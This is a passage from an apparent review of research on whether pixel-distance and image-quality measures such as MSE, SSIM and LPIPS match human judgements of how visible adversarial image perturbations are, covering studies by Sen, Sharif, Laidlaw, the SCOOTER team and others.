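This result is compatible with Fezza and colleagues' high correlations, because the perturbations in that study were similar in kind and varied enormously in size. An 18-fold difference in error would change such a ranking only slightly, but it matters greatly to an attacker who wants to stay just below the threshold. Sen and colleagues also compared attack noise mostly with patterns that do not fool a classifier. Their data show that MSE fails across different kinds of change, but they do not show that it misranks FGSM and PGD.

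### Why no other pixel norm can fix this

Another value of p might have worked where p = 2 failed, so the researchers also tested all the Lp norms at once. When a pattern changes s values by a steps each, its norm is a × s^(1/p). If any of these norms predicted when a change becomes noticeable, two patterns that change the same number of values would become noticeable at the same a.

On the cat image, they compared two patterns that each changed 288 red values, one scattered and one around the eyes. Participants noticed the scattered changes at a median of 62 steps and the changes around the eyes at 37. If location made no difference, the probability of a gap this large would be about 1 in 100,000. Pixel norms can't account for the gap because they don't depend on where the changes are.

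Colour also affects how noticeable a change is. On the panda, changes to 288 scattered red values became noticeable at 57.5 steps, but changes to all three colour values in each of 96 pixels, also 288 values in total, became noticeable at 31.

On the panda, people noticed a change to the central block at 6 steps, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. If norms with a finite p matched what people notice, the order would be reversed, because changing more values by the same amount increases every such norm. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the block stood out against the black-and-white animal.

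### Other measures and the 3-norm

SSIM also failed, since FGSM noise and the shift towards grey had clearly different SSIM values when participants first noticed them on the panda. The earth mover's distance failed too. It measures the work needed to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's, so it also ignores where the changes are.

The researchers then tried the L2 distance between the 2,048 features that Inception v3 computes just before its output. On the macaw, the median distance at the threshold was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for PGD noise. This is a harsh test because the PGD attack was designed to change this network's output. The result may not apply to LPIPS, which also uses network features and appears in the next section.

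Of all the measures, the 3-norm came closest to the participants' judgements. Two patterns on the panda help to show why a value of p between 2 and infinity does better than either:

| Measure | 288 red values, 57.5 steps each | All values, 9.5 steps each | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 16,560 | 2,547,929 | 154 |
| L2 distance | 976 | 4,920 | 5.0 |
| 3-norm | 380 | 613 | 1.6 |
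| L-infinity distance | 57.5 | 9.5 | 6.1 |

Participants found these two changes equally noticeable, so an ideal measure would give them the same value. L1 and L2 distance exaggerate changes spread over many values, while L-infinity distance exaggerates large changes to a few values.

The case for exactly 3 is weaker. Sen and colleagues divided each picture's distance from the original by the distance from the original to a black image, using the same measure for both. They then chose the measure whose ratios had the smallest standard deviation across all just noticeable pictures. This favours measures with small ratios. Ratios of 0.01 and 0.02 have a smaller standard deviation than ratios of 0.50 and 0.55, even though the first pair differs by a factor of two and the second by only 10%. The best p probably also depends on the mix of patterns. Sen and colleagues call the 3-norm an approximation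 and point out that it still varied considerably.

### Limits of the experiment

Sen and colleagues name three limits of their study. They cannot say which measure would be correct, because modelling human vision remains an open problem. Their participants saw the original before the change, whereas someone checking images in practice may never see it. The study covers only images, not sound or text.

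The study also used only three photographs, which is enough to refute a general rule but not to estimate thresholds for photographs in general. Participants watched the picture change in place as they pressed the key, which probably made faint changes easier to spot than in a still image. Attackers therefore can't treat the MSEs of 4.1 and 72 as safe limits, but the gap between them is strong evidence against MSE as a measure of how noticeable a change is. The team presented the study at a conference in 2020 as *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*.

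### What MSE leaves out

Engineers who work on image compression had known about these problems for years. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, explain that MSE is popular despite them because it is simple to compute and its smooth gradient makes it easy to minimize, but they show that it ignores several things that affect what people see. Being easy to minimize also makes MSE convenient for attacks.

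MSE does not depend on how the errors are arranged. Adding 20 to every pixel gives an MSE of 400 and makes the picture slightly brighter. Randomly adding 20 to some pixels and subtracting 20 from the others gives the same MSE but covers the picture in noise. SSIM, which Wang and Bovik helped to develop, is 0.982 for the brighter picture and 0.403 for the noisy one.

Wang and Bovik added the same error pattern to two photographs. It was much less visible in the one whose light and dark areas it followed. This relationship between the errors and the picture probably explains the macaw result. Moving light values down and dark values up mostly lowers the picture's contrast, while PGD noise adds a texture of its own.

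How noticeable an error is depends on the image content around it. Wang and Bovik spread noise evenly over a photograph of a person. The noise stood out on the face and other smooth areas but almost disappeared in patterned areas, an effect called masking. MSE gives every pixel the same weight, so it doesn't account for masking or for the extra attention people give to a cat's eyes.

Wang and Bovik also altered a photograph of Einstein in several ways. Six versions have MSEs between 306 and 313, but the alterations range from a harmless change in brightness to heavy blur and compression damage. Moving the whole picture slightly to one side gives an MSE of over 870 with almost no loss of quality.

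Masking may also explain an example from *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019). SHIELD is a defence that compresses images before classifying them. Cornelius and colleagues attacked it with PGD, allowing changes of up to 16 steps out of 255. They show photographs of a mountain and a koala whose perturbations both reached this L-infinity cap. The perturbation is visible on the mountain but not on the koala, even though the mountain's has the smaller L2 distance. Fur can hide noise that would stand out on smooth sky or snow. The researchers judged the visibility themselves, and two pictures don't show how often this happens, but both attacks are real and ranking them by MSE puts them in the wrong order.

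### Sharif and colleagues: neither necessary nor sufficient

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, had already tested whether a small Lp distance between two images is sufficient to guarantee that they look alike. They distinguish this from whether a small distance is necessary, meaning that images that look alike always have a small distance between them.

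Earlier work on rotated and shifted images shows that an image can look much like the original without having a low MSE. Sharif and colleagues give two examples: a dog that a classifier takes for a cat after a slight shift and rotation, and a horse that it takes for a truck. Both still look much like the originals, but their L2 distances are at least 15.83 on a scale where the maximum is 55.43. For these 32 by 32 images, this is an MSE of at least 5,300 with pixels from 0 to 255, so an attacker who kept MSE low would never find them.

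To test sufficiency, the researchers recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images. The participants saw one of three kinds of image:

- unaltered images
- adversarial images that the researchers had not designed to mislead people
- images at a similar distance from the originals that they had designed to mislead both people and the classifier

For the L0 test, they compared digits altered by the attack JSMA with digits that a team member had edited by hand to look like other digits. For the L2 and L-infinity tests, they used SSIM to guide the attacks, raising it for the images that should look normal and lowering it for the images that should mislead people. The table shows how often participants gave the correct label:

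| Distance from the original | Images | Unaltered | Not designed to mislead people | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: between 4% and 5% of pixels on average | MNIST digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity: 0.1 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L2 result is the most relevant to MSE. All the altered photographs had an L2 distance of exactly 6, yet participants recognized 89% of one group and 57% of the other. Their average confidence in their answers was 4.37 out of 5 for the first group and 2.97 for the second.

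However, an L2 distance of 6 is very large for CIFAR-10. It corresponds to an MSE of 762, which is 144 times the MSE at the usual L2 limit of 0.5. The L-infinity distance of 0.1 is also about three times the usual limit of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might be enough to ensure similarity, but that attacks might then fail to find adversarial examples. Their experiment shows that MSE does not determine what people see when perturbations are large, but leaves open whether it does within the usual limits.

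Labels are also a coarse test of stealth. If people give two images different labels, the images look different, but people can give the same label to a clean photograph and an obviously noisy one. Sen and colleagues designed their experiment partly to detect changes well before they affect the label.

Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM did not solve the problem either. When they swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph, the result had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original. Adding uniform noise to the original gave only 0.87, although the people remained the same. They recommend using human participants alongside any calculated measure.

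### Norm bounds as a way to keep the label fixed

Some researchers reply that norm bounds were never meant to model perception. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow explains that testing a classifier on altered images requires the correct label for each one, and that asking people to label them all is slow and expensive. If an altered image is close enough to a labelled one, the researcher can assume that it has the same label. Goodfellow therefore wants the bound to be as large as possible without changing the true label, even if people can see the change. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) similarly describes norm bounds as the usual way to ensure that an image's true label stays the same.

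This reply defends norm bounds in general, but Goodfellow discourages L2 distance. In his example, which uses MNIST digits with pixels from 0 to 1, a "4" and a "9" are only 2.83 apart in L2 distance. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a "4" moves it by 4.8, though it clearly remains a "4". An L2 limit that allowed the noisy "4" would also allow the "9". The L-infinity distance is 0.3 for the noise and 1.0 for the change of digit, so a limit of 0.3 would allow the noise but stop an attacker from fully erasing or drawing a stroke.

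The argument does justify using MSE as a limit in robustness tests, if the limit is small enough. For example, a change within the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10 is very unlikely to turn an image of a dog into one of a cat, so robust accuracy within that limit is meaningful whether or not people can see the perturbations. The same is true of minimum-norm attacks used to measure robustness. Work on norm-based attacks continues, as in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026).

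MSE is still an unreliable score for stealth, because two attacks can both preserve the label while one is much easier to see, and comparing their MSEs may not show which. A contest that used MSE to break ties, or a Pareto front that treated lower MSE as better hidden, would still need evidence from viewers.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, defines an adversarial example without using a norm, as an altered image that the classifier gets wrong even though its true label stays the same. This includes rotated and blurred images with a very high MSE. The drawback is that someone has to check the true labels, which norm bounds were meant to avoid.

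Stealth may also matter less to attackers than the research suggests. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would need imperceptible changes, and found no compelling case. For instance, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate the cropping. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less visible change can still help an attacker, for example by delaying detection.

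Attackers who need to hide their changes can ask people directly. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) built an evolutionary attack in which a person repeatedly picks the candidates that look most like the original. The attack needed only about ten rounds of questions to find a misclassified image. Different people made similar choices, and these could differ from choices based on L1 distance.

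## SCOOTER: image-quality measures against human judgement of unrestricted attacks

An altered image can look natural without being close to the original. Suppose an attacker turns a red wall blue in a photograph. If the wall fills a quarter of the image and its pixels change from (200, 60, 60) to (60, 60, 200), the MSE is about 3,270, which is 51 times the maximum under the usual cap of 8/255. A ranking by MSE would place this image far behind one covered in faint noise, yet someone who has never seen the original has no reason to doubt the blue wall and might well notice the noise.

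Unrestricted attacks recolour, restyle or regenerate an image with no cap on pixel differences. Without a cap, people may notice the change, so researchers need to test whether they do. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard procedure for this. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example by three conditions: people still give the altered image its true label, the classifier does not, and people's average rating of how modified such images look stays within a set tolerance of their rating for originals.

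### The question and the viewers

Participants saw one picture at a time, without its original, and rated it from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The instructions defined a real image as one straight from a camera. They also warned that the photographs were old and that indoor lighting can produce odd colours.

Fazlija and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, an online service for research studies, and accepted only those who reported fluent English and normal colour vision. Candidates then had to read five colour-vision plates without a mistake and pick out the edited photograph in at least five of six pairs. Those who passed rated 50 real photographs, 50 adversarial images from a single attack and six attention checks. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the checks. This left 346 people and 34,600 ratings, half of them for real photographs.

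The photographs were 2,966 ImageNet pictures, each showing one object and free of watermarks and filters. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, so the attacks had to make substantial changes. Three of them work on colour:

- SemAdv shifts the picture's hue and saturation but keeps its brightness value.
- cAdv recolours parts of the picture with a network made for colouring photographs.
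- Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolours each region using a library of realistic colours.

The other three use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step:

- DiffAttack changes the model's internal representation of the picture while trying to preserve its structure.
- AdvPP generates images that the classifier gets wrong but that keep the meaning of the original.
- ACA also searches the model's internal representation, and its results only vaguely resemble the original.

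### How real the images looked

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, altered images | Mean rating, real photographs | Gap | Highest possible share judged real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 31% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 11% |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 10% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 20% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 49% |
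| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 28% |

Fazlija and colleagues report mean ratings rather than how often people judged an image real, but the mean can be used to calculate an upper limit on that share. A "real" rating counts at least +1 and any other rating at least −2, so the share of "real" ratings is at most (mean + 2) / 3, which is shown in the last column. People judged fewer than half of the altered images real for every attack, and no more than about one in nine for cAdv and NCF.

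The researchers tested whether the two mean ratings were within 0.2 of each other, which was their criterion for an imperceptible attack. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. They chose 0.2 because the mean rating for the same real photographs varied by about that much between random groups of 50 participants. Every attack failed, and the smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance.

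Better fakes also made people doubt real photographs. In the AdvPP and ACA experiments, participants rated real photographs lower and took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. The ranking of attacks therefore depends on the score used, since SemAdv's images have a higher mean rating than ACA's, but ACA has the smaller gap between ratings of real and adversarial images.

The table in SCOOTER suggests a trade-off between success rate and imperceptibility, although the researchers conclude that the two are uncorrelated. The attack that succeeded most often, NCF, has the lowest rating, and the one that succeeded least often, AdvPP, has the highest. Across all six attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and mean rating is −0.83. Six attacks are too few to settle whether the trade-off is real. Part of the pattern may come from the selection effect seen in DEEPSEC, because people rated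 only successful images. AdvPP succeeded on only 241 photographs, which were probably the easiest to attack.

The test was demanding because half the pictures were altered, the study was titled "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Someone scrolling through photographs online would be less suspicious than the participants. The researchers acknowledge that attacking a robust classifier may also have required cruder changes than attacking an ordinary one would.

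They later ran the same study on a seventh attack, an unrestricted version of the method that won the 2021 ImageNet contest. Its images had a mean rating of −0.52, the same as AdvPP's, but only 3.6% of them fooled the classifier.

### Fifteen measures against the ratings

Fazlija and colleagues then compared people's ratings of individual images with 15 measures that score an altered image against its original, including PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and MAD, which did best in Fezza and colleagues' study. The table gives Spearman correlations, signed so that positive values mean agreement with the viewers. TOPIQ is a neural network trained to judge image quality.

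| Attack | Best measure | TOPIQ | Worst measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | TOPIQ, 0.459 | 0.459 | SSIM, 0.071 |
| cAdv | PieAPP, 0.169 | −0.057 | VIF, −0.087 |
| NCF | PSNR, 0.149 | 0.127 | WaDIQaM, 0.029 |
| DiffAttack | TOPIQ, 0.267 | 0.267 | CW-SSIM, 0.005 |
| AdvPP | TOPIQ, 0.097 | 0.097 | CW-SSIM, −0.156 |
| ACA | TOPIQ, 0.135 | 0.135 | CW-SSIM, 0.039 |

The ranking of the measures varied between attacks, and none was reliable across all six. PSNR ranked first for NCF, but its correlation was only 0.149. MSE would have the same correlation with the opposite sign. LPIPS was never the best measure. In Fezza and colleagues' study of noise-like attacks, PSNR had reached 0.958.

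Some of this drop comes from the ratings themselves. On average, each image had about 1.7 ratings for NCF, 2.2 for DiffAttack and 2.3 for ACA, compared with 18 in the earlier study. Averages of so few ratings are noisy, which limits how strongly any measure can correlate with them. NCF and cAdv images also had ratings close to the bottom of the scale, which left little variation to predict. The AdvPP result, where the best measure reached only 0.097, is the most convincing because each image had about ten ratings and the mean was far from either end of the scale.

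Measures that compare whole sets of images did no better. A combined ranking based mostly on such measures put NCF first and ACA last, almost the reverse of the human order. Set size may partly explain this. The Fréchet distance, one of these measures, is better when lower, and it was 147 for NCF and 1,865 for AdvPP. NCF had about 2,700 images to compare with the 2,966 originals, while AdvPP had 241, too few to match the originals' variety however natural each one looked.

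The researchers also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as a cheap substitute for human viewers. It flagged 95% of the NCF images as modified but only 29% of the AdvPP images. Newer models may do better.

### Looking real and looking unchanged

A more basic reason for the low correlations is that all 15 measures compute how far an image is from its original, which the participants never saw. The mismatch is clearest with ACA, which produces practically a new picture, so its distance from the original has little to do with whether it looks like a photograph.

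SCOOTER tests whether a picture looks real. That test suits attacks where the audience has only the altered version, such as uploading a picture to get past an automated filter or sending a doctored photograph to an insurer. The blue wall would work well in either case. Side-by-side comparison suits attacks where the audience has the original or remembers it. For example, the blue wall would fail at once if someone tampered in that way with a hospital scan that also exists in an archive.

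An image can also match the original side by side but look edited on its own, as a perfect copy will if the original has a strange colour cast. At best, MSE indicates only how noticeable a change is side by side, and even there Sen and colleagues found that equally noticeable changes to one photograph had MSEs from 1 to 90.

### How LPIPS works

LPIPS is a popular alternative to MSE for side-by-side comparison. It compares two images by the internal activations they produce in a neural network, usually one trained to label photographs. At every position in a layer, the network computes a list of values, one for each channel, and each channel responds to some feature such as an edge or a texture. The calculation has four steps:

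1. Run both images through the network and record the activations in each layer.
2. Scale the list of values at each position so that its L2 length is 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by √(w × h), where w and h are the layer's width and height, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the values into one long vector φ(x) for each image and take the L2 distance between the two vectors:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖

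Suppose a network has a single layer with four positions and two channels, and the values at one position change from (3, 4) to (4, 3) while the rest stay the same. Scaling turns these pairs into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), whose squared distance is 0.08. Dividing by the four positions gives 0.02, so the LPIPS distance is √0.02, or about 0.14. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would give a distance of zero, because both pairs scale to (0.6, 0.8).

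Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used this version in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. The original also gives each channel a weight learned from human judgements.

Laidlaw and his co-authors tested LPIPS on seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The attacks included L2, L-infinity, recolouring and spatial attacks, the last of which shift parts of the picture slightly. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the two images were identical, people answered "different" only 4.1% of the time.

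Average LPIPS, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. L2 distance did worse, even worse than LPIPS computed with an untrained network. This is good evidence that LPIPS can compare different kinds of attack, which MSE does badly. However, each average covers all the images for one attack at one strength. Averaging removes the differences between individual images, and the wide range of strengths raises the correlation, as it did in Fezza and colleagues' study. A high correlation was therefore easier to reach than in SCOOTER's image-by-image comparison.

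Laidlaw and colleagues also built attacks that limit LPIPS instead of a pixel distance. One, LPA, cut the accuracy of the most robust ImageNet classifier in the study to 2.4%. Among attacks that drew the same share of "different" answers, their two LPIPS attacks fooled classifiers more often than the other five kinds. L2 attacks were the strongest of those five, so limiting squared error can still produce attacks that are effective for how visible they are.

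### LPIPS can itself be attacked

Because LPIPS relies on a neural network, small perturbations can distort its scores too. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for perturbations that maximize LPIPS while changing no pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. LPIPS rose above 0.5 for nearly all of their ImageNet test images. Following Laidlaw and colleagues, they treat 0.5 as the point at which people can see a difference.

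They describe these changes as nearly imperceptible but did not test this with viewers. A cap of 0.05 is nearly 13 steps out of 255, more than the usual 8, and allows an MSE of up to 163, so some of the changes may have been visible. A second experiment used the usual cap of 8/255. LPIPS was used to predict which of two distorted versions of an image people found closer to the original. For ordinary distortions such as blur, the attack reduced its score from 74.6% to 64.2%. Guessing would give about 50%.

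Their replacement, R-LPIPS, learns its weights from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. Under the same attack, it scored 66.3% on ordinary distortions, a modest gain, but its score on unattacked images was 3.6 points lower. It did much better in the first experiment, where its values stayed well below 0.5 even when the perturbations targeted R-LPIPS itself.

These experiments make LPIPS overstate a difference, whereas an attacker who wants to hide a change needs the measure to understate it. Ghazanfari and colleagues came closer to that case when they attacked classifiers trained to withstand LPIPS-capped attacks. One classifier's accuracy was 9.8% under LPA with an LPIPS cap of 0.5, and 0.2% with an R-LPIPS cap of 0.5. But R-LPIPS gives lower values for the same perturbation, so its cap of 0.5 may simply allow larger changes.

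### Why an optimised measure becomes a poor judge

Any measure of visibility makes errors, whether or not it uses a neural network, and an attacker who searches for a low score tends to find images whose visibility the measure underestimates. Suppose one candidate has a true visibility of 5 and a score of 6, and another has a true visibility of 6 and a score of 4. The attacker keeps the second because its score is lower, even though it is easier to see. A longer search finds larger errors, and gradients let the attacker find them more directly. A measure's correlation with human judgement on images that were not optimised against it is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy under attack.

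*DASH*, by Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), is an example of an attack that optimises a measure and then reports it. DASH blends the outputs of ten existing attacks and adjusts the blend to minimize

1.3 × confidence in the true class + 1.0 × (1 − SSIM)

This is a weighted sum of effectiveness and stealth, in which a one-point fall in confidence offsets a 1.3-point loss of SSIM on a scale of 0 to 100. On one robust CIFAR-100 classifier, DASH succeeded on 99.8% of images with an average SSIM of 94.4. AdvAD, a rival attack based on diffusion models, succeeded on 79.1% with an SSIM of 83.2.

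The success rates are a fair comparison, but the SSIM figures favour DASH because it optimises for SSIM. Nafi and colleagues also report that DASH beats AdvAD on LPIPS and FID. These results are better evidence of stealth because the loss included neither measure, although an image that improves on one measure often improves on related ones. Reporting many measures, as Dai and colleagues did, helps, but the most direct check is still to show the finished images to people.

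### What recent papers claim from measures alone

*Anti-I2V*, by Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), uses adversarial perturbations to stop AI models from turning people's photographs into convincing fake videos. It makes some of these changes in Lab colour space, which describes each pixel by its lightness (L), its position between green and red (a) and its position between blue and yellow (b). There it changes a and b but not L, on the grounds that people notice changes in colour less than changes in brightness.

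The method from Vu and colleagues looks slightly worse than its rivals by the usual measures. Its SSIM of 0.80 is the lowest of six protection methods, and its PSNR of 32.2 dB is the second lowest. The best PSNR is 33.7 dB, which corresponds to about 30% lower MSE. Vu and colleagues argue that PSNR and SSIM don't fully match human vision, and that their changes are less noticeable than the scores indicate.

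The argument is plausible, since PSNR did particularly badly on colour changes in the TID2013 image collection. But that doesn't show that these particular changes are hard to see, and the two attacks that people spotted most easily in SCOOTER were both recolourings. Anti-I2V has another stage that alters broad patterns in the red, green and blue channels, so it can also change brightness. Vu and colleagues' only evidence on visibility comes from SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS, and their method ranks third of the six on LPIPS. A side-by-side test with viewers would suit this case, because the owner of a photograph knows what the original looked like.

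Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *RAID*, a collection of 216,000 adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. They measured the images at three caps on the change to any pixel value:

| Cap | Average LPIPS | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Even at the largest cap, the average LPIPS is below the 0.5 that Ghazanfari and colleagues treat as visible. All three sets would count as imperceptible by that threshold, but an SSIM of 0.47 suggests heavy damage, and versions of LPIPS differ in scale. Eddoubi and colleagues write that "we do not describe the RAID perturbations as imperceptible". In their view, a low LPIPS supports a claim of low measured distortion, but not a claim that people cannot see the change.
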